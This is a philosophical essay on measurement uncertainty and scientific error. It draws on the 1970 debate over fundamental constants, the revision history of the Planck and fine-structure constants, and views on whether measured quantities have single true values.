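1. Scientists make values more accurate largely by finding and correcting the errors in earlier ones.
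2. They can find an error only if someone states a value precisely enough to conflict with other results, and describes the measurement well enough for others to trace the cause.

On this view, a false value has still served its purpose if the laboratory reported it honestly and precisely and others could check it. The laboratory would deserve criticism if its report were too vague for anyone to find the error.

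### Peirce and Popper on learning from error

Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher who developed fallibilism, thought that inquiry corrects itself if people pursue it far enough. His 1878 essay *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* uses the speed of light as an example. One person measures it from the apparent shifts of stars, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others with apparatus on the ground. Their results differ at first, but Peirce expects them to converge as each person improves their own method.

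Peirce knew this process from his own work. He measured gravity with pendulums for the United States Coast Survey and showed that the stand of a widely used pendulum swayed slightly as it swung. The sway made each swing take longer, so the calculated gravity was too low. Once he had measured the effect, other surveyors could correct for it.

Karl Popper put more weight on trying to prove claims false. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argued that scientists should prefer bold conjectures, which rule out a lot and are therefore easy to test. A more precise claim rules out more. If a laboratory reports a block's mass as 100.0 g with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 g, a later value of 101.0 g conflicts with it. Had the laboratory stated an uncertainty of 1 g, the later value would be unremarkable and would give nobody a reason to check the reference weight.

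Popper admired bold theories, meaning ones that seemed improbable before anyone tested them, such as Einstein's theory of gravity. A measurement is not bold in quite the same way, because a laboratory is supposed to report the value that its evidence makes most probable. Popper's argument supports stating that value as precisely as the evidence allows, but not more precisely.

### The debate of 1970

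Physicists argued about this at a 1970 conference in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in a session on whether to abolish least-squares adjustments of the constants. The panelists disagreed about what a reviewer should do when good measurements conflict, though none of them wanted to abolish the adjustments.

Peter Bender thought that most people who use the constants want the most accurate values possible at the time, with uncertainties they can rely on. When measurements conflicted, reviewers usually dropped one side and made no allowance for having dropped the wrong one. Bender pointed out that this biases the result. If a reviewer drops the low measurements, the true value is more likely to be below the published value than above it, and it has more than a 30% chance of being over one standard uncertainty away. He proposed averaging over the possible explanations of the conflict, which would usually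 give a wider uncertainty.

Barry Taylor replied that the recommended numbers were the least important product of a review. As Grégis recounts, Taylor valued the process more, because it uncovers mistakes in experiments and calculations and tests whether the theories of physics agree with one another. DuMond had made a similar point in 1965, calling consistency the only way physicists can test whether they are on the right track.

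One of Taylor's three arguments against widening the uncertainties was that it throws away information, because it treats every measurement as doubtful when probably only some are. Another was that if a reviewer takes a side, physicists who disagree have more reason to do a new experiment, because they could prove the reviewer wrong rather than just add one more number to an average.

The third argument was that a wrong choice would harm few people. In 1967, new measurements showed that many accepted constants had to change by four or five times their stated uncertainties, and Taylor said hardly anyone complained. Most scientists don't need the last few digits, and those who do will read the original papers. Taylor compared a value with a narrow uncertainty to a sharp knife, which is useful to people who know how to handle it. He also suggested printing a warning on every table of constants,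 preferably in large red letters.

E. Richard Cohen and Jesse DuMond had been harsher in their 1965 review, where they attacked the idea that overstating an uncertainty "for safety" is a virtue. In a passage that Grégis quotes, they said that overstating it conceals the facts from other scientists and may hide a discrepancy that would have led to a discovery. They called it "unworthy timidity" in an author who hopes to avoid contradiction. They wanted as little bias as possible toward either overstating or understating uncertainties.

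### A wrong choice that Taylor defended

Taylor's main example was a choice Cohen and DuMond had made in the same review. They had two conflicting values for the fine-structure constant, α, which physicists usually quote as its inverse. Measurements on deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave 137.0388, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0006. Measurements on ordinary hydrogen gave 137.0352, with an uncertainty of 0.0017. The two values differed by 2.0 times their combined uncertainty.

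Cohen and DuMond dropped the hydrogen value because, as DuMond explains, it depended on a correction for the proton's internal structure that theorists could not calculate with confidence. The present value, 137.0360, is closer to the hydrogen value than to the one they kept.

The table compares their choice with some alternatives. For Bender's method, it assumes a 60% chance that the deuterium value was right, a 20% chance that the hydrogen value was right, and a 20% chance that both uncertainties were too small.

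| Treatment of the two values | 1/α | Standard uncertainty | Distance from the present value, in standard uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deuterium only, as Cohen and DuMond chose | 137.0388 | 0.0006 | 4.7 |
| Hydrogen only | 137.0352 | 0.0017 | 0.5 |
| Weighted mean, widened by the Birge ratio | 137.0384 | 0.0011 | 2.1 |
| Bender's method | 137.0380 | 0.0017 | 1.1 |

Bender's method would have given people a much better idea of how wrong the value might be. But Taylor judged that the wrong choice had been more useful than an average. Anyone testing the theory of electromagnetism had to compare it with each of the two values separately, and several theorists studied the hydrogen correction because of the conflict. The 1967 measurements resolved the conflict. They used the Josephson effect, a quantum effect in superconductors that links voltage to frequency, and led to a value of about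 137.036. This was nearly five standard uncertainties from Cohen and DuMond's value, but would have been little more than one from Bender's.

William Parker, who made those measurements with Taylor and Donald Langenberg, told the conference that it was thrilling to find their measured ratio of the electron's charge to the Planck constant four uncertainties from the accepted value, and that a gap of 1.5 would not have had the same effect. Bender himself described geodesists, who measure the shape of the Earth, as giving up on greater accuracy because a table gave such a wide uncertainty for the speed of light. (Another participant replied that their measurements didn't depend on that value.)

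Langenberg's experience was the opposite. He first decided that the Josephson measurement was worth trying after looking at Cohen and DuMond's table of constants, which gave wide uncertainties. He hadn't noticed that they were three times the standard uncertainty, and said he might have been less encouraged if he had. Cohen and DuMond had tripled them despite their own attack on safety margins. Cohen said this was perhaps because they were uneasy about the data they had rejected.

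These stories don't establish that narrow uncertainties lead to more discoveries. Taylor's argument about lost information is also weaker than it looks, because neither "137.0380 ± 0.0017" nor "137.0388 ± 0.0006" shows that two experiments disagreed. That information is in the full report, where Taylor himself required reviewers to explain their choice and summarise the alternatives. A reviewer could do that and still publish Bender's uncertainty.

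The argument is stronger when applied to averaging results that conflict badly. Churchill Eisenhart, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards, described a reference sample of steel whose nitrogen content the Bureau had measured by two methods. One gave 3,640 parts per million and the other 4,807, and the results within each method varied by far less than the difference between the two values. Eisenhart warned that using the midpoint, about 4,220, would almost certainly introduce a hidden error into later measurements made with the sample. It would also reduce the incentive to find out which method was at fault.

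### The Planck constant since 1963

The recommended values of the Planck constant, which Grégis plots from 1941 onwards, are a longer test of whether scientists correct their errors. Birge's 1929 value was 1.2% too low, and his 1941 value, about 6.624 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, was only 0.03% too low. The table continues from the 1963 review, in units of 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. The second-to-last column gives the change from the previous value, divided by the previous value's uncertainty. The last column gives the distance from 6.62607015, the value metrologists fixed in 2019, divided by the row's own uncertainty.

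| Review | Value | Standard uncertainty | Change from previous value | Distance from fixed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 6.62559 | 0.00016 | – | 3.0 |
| 1969 | 6.626196 | 0.000050 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 1973 | 6.626176 | 0.000036 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 1986 | 6.6260755 | 0.0000040 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 1998 | 6.62606876 | 0.00000052 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2002 | 6.6260693 | 0.0000011 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2006 | 6.62606896 | 0.00000033 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
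| 2010 | 6.62606957 | 0.00000029 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2014 | 6.626070040 | 0.000000081 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The error fell from 72 parts per million in 1963 to less than 0.02 in 2014. Yet several values fell well outside the range given with the previous value, and most differed from the fixed value by more than twice their stated uncertainty. Many of the claims about the constant were therefore false if read as ranges, even though the constant became much better known.

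The 1969 jump came mostly from the wrong choice about α. DuMond noted that the electron's charge, *e*, would rise by three times the relative change in α. Since α is proportional to *e*²/*h*, where *h* is the Planck constant, *h* should rise by five times that change. The correction to α was about 20 parts per million, which predicts a rise in *h* of about 100 parts per million. The actual rise was 91 parts per million. Physics Today's *Josephson Effect Permits New Look at Fundamental Constants* (1969) reported that the new values had changed by several standard deviations, while their estimated errors were about a third as large as before.

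A recommended value can also lag behind the evidence. Taylor and Cohen (1990) reported in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* that new results already allowed uncertainties five to seven times smaller than those in the 1986 set. The next set was dated 1998.

The 2002 value came closest to Bender's approach. Two methods of determining the constant disagreed, so the CODATA committee widened the uncertainties of the conflicting data, and the uncertainty of the result doubled. The value's error turned out to be within that stated uncertainty. Taylor had feared that widening would remove the incentive to investigate such conflicts, but physicists kept investigating this one and had largely resolved it by the time they fixed the constant.

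### Accuracy as the work of a community

Grégis concludes from the debate that no single laboratory can guarantee that its value is accurate, because nobody can compare a measured value with the true value. But scientists can find the cause of a discrepancy and correct it, and he argues that this brings them closer to the truth even if they can't say how close they are. He therefore regards accuracy as something a community achieves over time.

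The correction of Millikan's value for the electron's charge fits this view. DuMond reports that before Millikan accepted the higher x-ray value, he objected that x-rays sampled only the surface of a crystal, where the atoms might be spaced differently. DuMond and his colleagues then did experiments that ruled this out. Physicists traced the error to the figure Millikan had used for the viscosity of air. Millikan had stated an uncertainty of about 0.1%. If he had stated 0.6%, the two values would have agreed.

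However, correction doesn't happen automatically. At the 1970 conference, J. Geist recalled the history of the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates the heat a perfectly black body radiates to its temperature. William Coblentz published a measured value in about 1915. In 1929 Birge calculated the constant from other constants, including the Planck constant, and got nearly the same result. Physicists then gradually stopped measuring it, although both values were off by about 1%, well beyond their stated uncertainties of about 0.1%.

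Both values were precise and open to checking, so those qualities aren't enough to ensure that errors are found. Someone has to check the values, preferably by a method that doesn't share the same faults. Grégis accepts this and says that institutions have to encourage a variety of methods and guard against a bandwagon effect, in which scientists favour results that match the accepted value.

Scientists who follow up every discrepancy will also waste some effort. Bokulich and Bocchi cite the historian Thomas Kuhn, who joked that a fifth law of thermodynamics prevents any experiment from giving quite the expected number. He thought the great majority of such discrepancies disappear on closer inspection. A few persist, such as the one between Newton's theory and the orbit of Uranus, which led astronomers to discover Neptune. Narrower uncertainties make it easier to notice the few that matter,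 but uncertainties that are too narrow also lead scientists to investigate gaps that are due to chance.

### Security against sensitivity

The philosopher Kent Staley's distinction between security and sensitivity describes the choice between Bender and Taylor in more general terms. A result is *secure* if it would still hold even if something had gone wrong in any of the ways the scientists can't rule out. A result is *sensitive* if it can help scientists decide between hypotheses. One way to make a result more secure is to weaken it, for example by widening its uncertainty, but widening the uncertainty also makes the result less sensitive. In Grégis's account, Bender gave up sensitivity for security and Taylor did the reverse.

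James Bradley's work in the 1720s shows how much can depend on a measurement's sensitivity. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, recount how Bradley set out to confirm Robert Hooke's report of parallax, a yearly shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. Bradley put the uncertainty of his observed positions at 2 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He found that stars moved up to about 20 arcseconds either way, but at the wrong times of year for parallax. The shift came from the Earth's motion combined with the finite speed of light, which Hooke had not taken into account. If Bradley's uncertainty had been 20 arcseconds instead of 2, he could easily have missed the shift.

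Beauchemin and Staley also argue that a report can help other scientists even if it states no uncertainty. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light by sending a beam through the gaps in a spinning toothed wheel to a distant mirror and back. He gave no uncertainty, and his value was about 5% too high. But he varied the conditions, averaged 28 measurements and promised his colleagues a full account to examine. Alfred Cornu repeated the experiment in the 1870s, wrote 75 pages on possible errors in the method, and reported a speed of 300,400 ± 300 km/s.

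Cornu's value was too high by about 600 km/s, twice his stated uncertainty of 300 km/s. He had aimed for that precision and argued that each source of error was small enough to be consistent with it, but he had not added the sources together. Because he described them one by one, a later physicist could check each of them, which would have been impossible if he had only reported a wider range. Taylor similarly asked experimenters to publish enough detail for others to update a result ten years later, and to keep copies of their notebooks in a safe.

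Details like these ease the trade-off between security and sensitivity. A laboratory can list the sources of error it has identified, state the uncertainty they produce, and say separately how likely it thinks it is to have missed others. Readers can then use the stated uncertainty for a sensitive test, or widen it if they want more security.

### Whether replacing one false value with another is progress

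Two of the main philosophical accounts of scientific progress give different reasons for thinking that physicists could have made progress between the 1969 and 1973 values of the Planck constant even if both values were false.

According to Ilkka Niiniluoto, science progresses when scientists replace the claims they accept with claims closer to the truth, so one false value can be an improvement on another. For example, the error in the accepted value of the Planck constant, in units of 10⁻³⁴ J s, fell from 0.000126 in 1969 to 0.000106 in 1973 and 0.000005 in 1986.

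Alexander Bird argues instead that science progresses when scientific knowledge grows. A false value can't be knowledge on the usual definition, so Bird has to find something true that the physicists came to know, such as a range that contains the constant. In 1973 they could know that it was between 6.625 and 6.627, even though they were wrong about the later digits. By 2014 they could know a far narrower range.

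The two accounts disagree about lucky guesses. In 1929 Birge's values for the Planck constant, the speed of light and the electron's charge implied that 1/α was 137.29. The astronomer Arthur Eddington argued from pure theory that 1/α had to be a whole number, which he first calculated as 136 and then changed to 137. The present value is 137.036, so if physicists had replaced Birge's value with Eddington's second number in 1930, they would have moved much closer to the truth. But Eddington's reasoning was unsound, so on Bird's account they would have gained no knowledge of the constant by doing so.

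Niiniluoto can answer that scientific progress concerns only claims that scientists accept on good evidence. He also distinguishes real progress from estimated progress, which is judged on the evidence available at the time. That removes much of the disagreement about Eddington, but Bird still treats good evidence as part of progress itself, while Niiniluoto treats it as a means of getting closer to the truth.

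The distinction between real and estimated progress also applies to the 2006 value of the Planck constant. It rested on more evidence than the 2002 value and had a smaller uncertainty, so it looked like progress at the time, but it was slightly further from the fixed value. Physicists may still have learned things about their instruments in those four years that helped them reach better values later.

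Someone who thinks values are published so that others can find the errors in them should want corrections that both improve the values and explain the errors. Correcting Millikan's value for the electron's charge brought several constants closer to the truth. It also explained why six methods had agreed on a Planck constant that was 1.2% too low, which a new number without an explanation would not have done.

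### People who cannot wait for the correction

Grégis recognises that this account of accuracy is of little use to someone who has to decide today whether water is safe to drink. That person needs the present value to be reliable and can't wait for scientists to correct it.

Suppose the limit for lead in drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre. A laboratory reports 9.0, with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 from the sources of error it has identified. If nothing else is wrong and the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the water is over the limit is about 0.04%. But suppose that one time in ten such a laboratory has overlooked a fault, and that the standard uncertainty is then 2 micrograms per litre. The chance is now

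0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.31 ≈ 0.03

or about 3%, which is more than 70 times higher. An official who relied on the narrower figure would seriously underestimate the risk.

Taylor assumed that users who need accuracy will read the original papers, which may be true of physicists testing a theory but is unlikely to be true of everyone who relies on a water test. His remark that nobody complained about the changes of 1967 is also less reassuring than he intended. It disturbed Eisenhart, who thought people would take proper care over uncertainties only when some engineer needed the last digits to avoid a disaster. Eisenhart quoted the statistician Walter Shewhart, who held that an applied scientist has to get enough data before making an estimate that others will act on, rather than just do the best possible job with the data available.

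The laboratory could test a second sample of the water by a different method. If the results disagree, the official should keep people from drinking the water until someone finds out why. Discrepancies are therefore useful here too, provided the laboratory looks for them before anyone relies on the result.

Langenberg asked the 1970 panel, half jokingly, about publishing two sets of constants, a safe one for general use and a dangerous one for specialists. Taylor thought one set would do, because cautious users could round off the last digits. Rounding might be enough for the physical constants but not for the water, because an official who sees 9 instead of 9.0 still wouldn't know that there is a 3% chance of exceeding the limit.

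### Why this view accepts that values are wrong

A revised value can be false and still have led to a better one. People sometimes defend such a value by citing the improvement, but that is a reason to be glad someone published it, not to deny that it was false. Nobody could have learned from finding the error in Millikan's value for the electron's charge if the value had been correct. Taylor called Cohen and DuMond's choice of α incorrect, and also said that it had served a very useful purpose.

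Someone who values being corrected has to say that the later measurement revealed an error in the earlier claim. This is the main difference from the view that judges a value by the evidence of its time, which allows the earlier claim to stand.

An error is worth finding when it came from careful work, because its cause may also affect other careful work. If a physicist invented a value of 6.500000 for the Planck constant, with an uncertainty of 0.000001, the claim would be precise and easy to refute. But refuting it would teach people nothing about the constant or how to measure it, because the value didn't come from a measurement.

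Scientists who accept this view also have to accept being wrong fairly often. Peter Franken, a physicist at the University of Michigan, told the 1970 conference that some experimenters, including very distinguished ones, stated uncertainties so large that nobody could prove them wrong. He thought good experimenters who stated their uncertainties properly would be wrong about 30% of the time over their careers.

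## Whether there is one true value to miss

When Franken said that good experimenters would be wrong about 30% of the time, he assumed that each of them was measuring something with a definite true value. That assumption is natural for the charge of the electron but less obvious for most things people measure, such as the length of a table.

### The length of a table

Suppose a carpenter measures a steel-topped table and gets 2.340 m, with a standard uncertainty of 1 mm. The ends aren't perfectly straight, so the distance between them varies by 0.2 mm from place to place. The steel also lengthens by about 0.03 mm for each degree of warming. The carpenter can ignore both effects. But a laser instrument can measure to a thousandth of a millimetre, and at that level "the length of the table" could mean many different distances. Specifying a line across the table and a temperature would narrow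 this down, but only to the scale of atoms, where the edge vibrates and it is unclear whether a speck of rust belongs to the table.

JCGM defines definitional uncertainty as the part of the uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand", the quantity being measured. It notes that this is the smallest uncertainty anyone can achieve in practice for that measurand. A better instrument can't reduce it. The laboratory would need a more detailed definition, and would then be measuring a slightly different quantity. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) gives the example of a drilled hole, whose "diameter" is clear enough for rough work but not for very accurate work, because no hole is perfectly round.

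The choice of definition can also change the ± figure. Willink, in *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability*, imagines a rod with one rough end, so that its length differs from point to point. Suppose these lengths have a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, and a laboratory averages exact readings at 25 random points. As an estimate of the rod's mean length, the average has a standard uncertainty of 0.1/√25 = 0.02 mm. As an estimate of the length at one particular point that a customer will use later, its uncertainty is

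√(0.02² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.102 mm

If the customer finds that the rod is 0.08 mm shorter at that point than the reported average, the gap is only 0.8 times the second uncertainty. It is four times the first uncertainty, but that was for the mean length, which the customer hasn't measured, so the gap doesn't show a serious mistake.

### What the vocabulary says about true values

JCGM's current vocabulary defines a true value as one "consistent with the definition of a quantity", which allows for more than one. Its notes describe an older approach that treats the true value as unique and a newer one in which an incomplete definition leaves a set of true values. Other approaches do without true values. The vocabulary treats fundamental constants as having a single true value, and other measurands as having an "essentially unique" one if their definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the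 rest of the measurement uncertainty.

Metrologists also no longer define error only in terms of a true value. Ehrlich's *Overview and rationale of VIM3* shows that the definition changed between two editions of the vocabulary, from the result minus a true value to the measured value minus a reference value. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), treats true values as one kind of reference value, to allow for "differing perspectives".

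The drafters could not agree on whether to redefine uncertainty as doubt about the measurand's value, as the guide's 2023 introduction does. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), two-thirds of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar were in favour, but half also wanted more justification. Some critics objected that the new definition suits only measurands with a single value. The committee kept the old definition in the draft it sent to a vote.

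"Wrong" has a clear meaning only if definitional uncertainty is small enough. JCGM compares it with the other sources of uncertainty. If it is a tenth as large as the rest combined, it raises the total by only 0.5%, and if it is a third as large, by about 5%. To judge a particular value, though, the important comparison is with the size of the miss. For example, if every reasonable definition of the table's length gives a value between 2.3399 and 2.3401 m, the miss should be compared with that 0.0002 m range.

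| Reported range (m) | Lengths that the definition allows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.339 to 2.341 | all inside | true on every definition |
| 2.349 to 2.351 | all outside | false on every definition |
| 2.34003 to 2.34007 | some inside, some outside | depends on the definition |

A reported range is wrong if it excludes every value that the definition allows. Definitional uncertainty therefore can't explain an error much larger than the spread of those values. A fingerprint might add 0.0001 g to the metal block, but the first laboratory's value was 0.3 g too low.

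### Teller's argument against a single true value

In *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, the philosopher Paul Teller argues that even the fundamental quantities lack a single true value in the usual sense. His argument is about language. A phrase such as "the temperature of the water in this glass" doesn't refer to any one number, because nothing about the water or how people use the phrase connects it with one number rather than another close by. He doesn't deny that nature contains exact quantities, and his objection isn't that we can't know them.

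Part of the problem is that objects and conditions are vague. Someone who asks for the speed of sound in the Sydney Opera House hasn't said whether that includes the foyer or whether the doors are open. Specifying dry air at 273.15 K helps, but Teller reads "273.15" as accurate only to within 0.005 K. Because the speed of sound varies as the square root of the temperature, this leaves a range of about 3 mm/s on either side of 331 m/s.

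Units have a similar problem. Physicists define the second by a caesium atom at absolute zero, a temperature that no real atom can reach. General quantities such as mass are even harder to define, because physicists identify them by their roles in theories. Mass means something different in Newton's theory, relativity and quantum field theory, and none of these theories is exactly true.

If such a phrase is taken to refer to a range of values that are all close enough, Teller asks what they are supposed to be close to. For the speed of sound, one could collect the speeds at every exact temperature and pressure the description allows, but would still have to choose between the speed of a wave's crests and that of a pulse. For units and theories, nobody can list the possible improvements without already having the better theories.

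Teller thinks we treat the world as if it contained exact values, and that this is a useful idealisation. He doesn't conclude that we should stop talking about accuracy. He compares this to saying when John arrived home, if John turned off the car at 4:59:32, crossed the threshold at 5:00:02 and hung up his hat at 5:00:05. No single instant is the time of arrival, but "five o'clock" will do for almost any purpose. By the same standard, "six o'clock" would be wrong. Teller himself distinguishes errors that don't matter at present from getting things badly wrong.

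The charge of the electron shows both the strength and the limits of his argument. In quantum field theory, the effective charge is larger at very short distances. In some high-energy collisions, the fine-structure constant is about 1/128 instead of 1/137, which corresponds to an effective charge 3.5% larger. That difference is about six times Millikan's error, so "the charge of the electron" does need a definition. But physicists define it as the charge at large distances, which is what Millikan measured with his oil drops. By that definition, Millikan's value was 0.6% too low.

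### Tal on accuracy relative to a model

Teller builds on work by the philosopher Eran Tal, who studied how metrologists judge the accuracy of atomic clocks. Because they can't compare a clock with a perfect second, they make a theoretical model of each clock, estimate how far its departures from ideal conditions shift its rate, and correct for those shifts. They list the size of each remaining uncertainty in an uncertainty budget, then compare the clocks with one another.

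In a passage that Teller quotes, Tal gives two conditions for measurement uncertainties to be adequate. The results of "sufficiently diverse" measuring processes must agree within their stated uncertainties, and those uncertainties must come from appropriate models of each process. Which models are appropriate depends on the best theories available. Accuracy in this sense is therefore relative to a model, and people can judge it without access to a true value. For example, if two clocks differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one of those uncertainties is inadequate.

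The requirement of diversity is important because it would have excluded Birge's six 1929 results for the Planck constant, which all used Millikan's value for the electron's charge. But diverse methods don't guarantee a correct value. Bokulich and Bocchi recount that in 1941 Birge combined eight results from four quite different methods and got a speed of light that was 16 km/s too low, about four times its probable error. By the theories and models of 1941, the uncertainties could reasonably have passed Tal's test, and his account explains well why physicists were entitled to trust them even though the value was too low.

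In *Modeling measurement*, Mari and Giordani keep both truth and models by treating a value as true of a quantity *as modelled*, while the uncertainty also covers how well the model fits the actual object. Their example is finding the area of a sheet of paper by treating it as a rectangle and multiplying its sides. Suppose a sheet is 297 mm long and 210 mm wide at the bottom, but only 209 mm wide at the top. A rectangle with the bottom width has an area of exactly 62,370 mm². If the sheet's sides are straight and its top and bottom are parallel, its area is about 62,220 mm², or 0.24% less, so the error comes from the model rather than the multiplication.

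### The realist reply

In *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, Isaac (2019) accepts that every advanced measurement depends on models, but argues that successful measurement still gives us information about features of the world that don't depend on us. His main evidence is that methods with different assumptions produce the same number.

Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, is his main example. Jean Perrin derived it from the random jiggling of particles in a liquid. Millikan, for whom that jiggling was only a source of noise, derived it by dividing the known charge of a mole of electrons by the charge of one electron. Other physicists used the radiation from hot bodies and the blue of the sky. All these methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement doesn't prove that assumption in the way Isaac has in mind, but none of them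 assumed a value for the constant.

Isaac also argues that numbers are harder to adjust than categories. A biologist can remove an awkward case by redrawing the boundary of a group, but nobody can change the distance between 98 and 101. If repeated measurements scatter, a new definition can't remove the scatter unless there is some stable feature of the world to measure. By 2014 physicists were measuring Avogadro's constant to at least nine significant figures, up from two or three in the late nineteenth century.

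Isaac concludes that measurement reveals "fixed points", stable features whose numerical relations survive even when scientists replace the theory that describes them. This modest realism is enough to make sense of the claim that a value was wrong. But Isaac goes too far in calling the evidence for fixed points "incontrovertible", at least if he means the evidence for their values as well as their existence. The 1941 measurements of the speed of light converged too, but on the wrong value.

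Willink defends a definite target for a different reason. If a laboratory gives a 68% chance that a value lies in some range, there has to be a value that could lie in it. Willink proposes defining one where necessary, for example as the midpoint of all the lengths that the definition of the table allows. Teller could object that the ends of that range are also vague, but a small shift in them moves the midpoint too little to matter to a carpenter who is off by 10 mm.

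De Courtenay and Grégis treat the true value as a "regulative idea", a common target that guides scientists as they criticise and correct one another's results, even if they can never confirm that they have hit it.

### Temperature before there was a standard

The hardest cases are those in which scientists were still working out what they were measuring. Isaac summarises the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of temperature. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that liquids that felt warmer had expanded, and built instruments that showed which of two things was hotter without giving a number. These instruments sometimes contradicted the sense of touch that had given people a reason to trust them. For example, caves feel cooler in summer than in winter, but the instruments showed that they are warmer.

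To put numbers on the scale, people had to assume that the liquid expanded evenly with temperature, which they couldn't check without a thermometer they already trusted. The choice of liquid makes a large difference. A glass thermometer filled with water, marked 0 at the freezing point and 100 at the boiling point, and divided equally between them, reads only about 27 at what we now call 50 °C. Its reading even falls slightly as the water warms from 0 to 4 °C.

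The boiling point was uncertain too. The reading depended on the shape and material of the vessel, the position of the thermometer and what counted as boiling. Water with little dissolved air can also get hotter than its usual boiling point without bubbling. Investigators used their imperfect thermometers to find conditions that gave steadier readings, then used those conditions to make better thermometers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and improves on it.

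Whether the water thermometer's reading of 27 degrees was wrong depends on what its first user meant to measure. The reading was 23 degrees too low by the modern scale, but the user had no such scale to compare it with. If "27 degrees" meant only that the water had completed 27% of its expansion, it was correct and still is. If the user was trying to measure whatever makes mercury, air and water all expand, the reading was inaccurate from the start. The second interpretation fits the history better, because investigators treated disagreements between instruments as a problem to solve. They would have had no reason to do so if each instrument had defined its own quantity.

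Chang would resist the idea that later thermometers came closer to the truth. He thinks scientists can judge progress only by standards such as consistency and precision, because they have no access to temperature apart from their theories and instruments. Isaac replies that those standards are demanding. Investigators couldn't just decide that differently shaped vessels gave the same boiling point, because their measurements differed. This supports calling the early reading inaccurate, but not calling the person who took it careless.

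### When a revision changes the question

A revision corrects a value if the old and new numbers are measurements of the same quantity. One test is to imagine the earlier measurement without its errors. If Millikan had used the right viscosity for air, his value for the electron's charge would have been much closer to the present one, so the later value was a correction. A perfect measurement of a steel rod at 23 °C would still differ from its length at 20 °C, so replacing one with the other changes which quantity is reported.

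New theories can make this harder to see. According to Teller, "mass" was not ambiguous between rest mass and relativistic mass before 1905, because nobody knew of the distinction. The relativistic mass of an electron at 60% of the speed of light is 1.25 times its rest mass. A physicist who reports the larger figure hasn't shown that an earlier value for the rest mass was 20% too low.

### Fixing the speed of light and the Planck constant

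Since 1983, nobody has been able to revise the speed of light in metres per second by measuring it. Before then, the metre was defined as a certain number of wavelengths of orange light from krypton atoms, and the second was defined using caesium atoms, so the speed of light had to be measured. The accepted figure was 299,792,458 m/s, with an uncertainty of about 1 m/s, mostly from the krypton standard. In 1983 the General Conference on Weights and Measures made that figure exact by redefining the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Someone who times a pulse of light along a track is therefore now measuring the track's length.

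This decision didn't make light travel at a constant speed. Bokulich and Bocchi quote W. R. C. Rowley's explanation that if the speed ever changed, the size of the metre would change "in sympathy" and the number would stay the same. The uncertainty moved to the realisation of the metre, the work of producing an actual length that matches the definition. The wavelength of the krypton light, which had been exact, now had to be measured.

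The Planck constant went through the same change in 2019. A Kibble balance compares the weight of an object with an electromagnetic force, using electrical standards that depend on the Planck constant. It therefore measures the ratio of the constant to the object's mass. Before then, the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, so physicists could use a known mass to find the Planck constant. Now that the constant has an exact value, they use the same instrument to find the mass.

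Maguire and Maguire's *On the Measurability* discusses the view that the prototype metre could not be measured within the metric system because it was the standard. The prototype kilogram had the same status until 2019, when its mass became uncertain by about 10 micrograms. The Planck constant had the same relative uncertainty until its value was fixed that year. National laboratories still don't agree perfectly when they realise the new kilogram, so metrologists use a consensus value.

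If the measurements used to set the fixed value of the Planck constant shared an undetected fault, physicists will leave the constant unchanged and find that the new kilogram differs slightly from the old one.

### Comparing old values with the fixed ones

Earlier measured values can still be compared with the fixed numbers if the old and new units are close enough. Metrologists chose the fixed numbers to keep the change in units as small as possible. In Michelson's time the metre was the distance between two marks on a metal bar, which people could compare with other lengths to one or two parts in ten million. His speed of light was 12 parts per million too high, an error at least fifty times larger, so the change of units can't explain it. Birge's Planck constant of 1929 was off by more than 1%, so any change in the kilogram is irrelevant.

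The comparison becomes doubtful only for the last values before a redefinition. The Planck constant recommended in 2014 was 17 parts per billion below the number fixed in 2019, a gap of 1.4 times its stated uncertainty. But in 2019 metrologists knew the relation between the old and new kilograms only to about 10 parts per billion. Much of the gap could therefore come from the change of unit, so the gap is weak evidence that the 2014 value was too low.

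## What the author of a hedged claim must take back

Even if a quantity has one true value and a laboratory missed it, what the laboratory has to take back depends on what it claimed. Suppose the first laboratory weighs the metal block, gets 100.0 g with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 g, and puts one of these sentences on the certificate:

- "The mass is between 99.8 and 100.2 g."
- "The mass is probably between 99.8 and 100.2 g."
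- "Our best estimate of the mass is 100.0 g."

A year later, the better balance gives 100.3 g, with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 g. The unhedged claim was false because the mass is outside the range. The claim about the best estimate may still be true because it is about what the laboratory's evidence supported.

The claim with "probably" is harder to judge because whether it was true depends on which evidence counts, and philosophers of language disagree about that. The chance that the mass was in the range was about 68% on the evidence the laboratory had, but is less than one in a million on current evidence.

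### Whose evidence counts

Philosophers call words such as "probably", "might" and "must" epistemic modals when people use them to express how much they know. According to the traditional account, contextualism, whether a claim with such a word is true depends on the evidence available where and when someone makes it. *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive* (MacFarlane 2008) describes and rejects the simplest version, in which only the speaker's own evidence counts. If Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, she speaks truly as long as nothing she knows rules it out. This explains why people feel free to say "might" when they don't know. On this view, the laboratory's "probably" claim about the block was true and still is.

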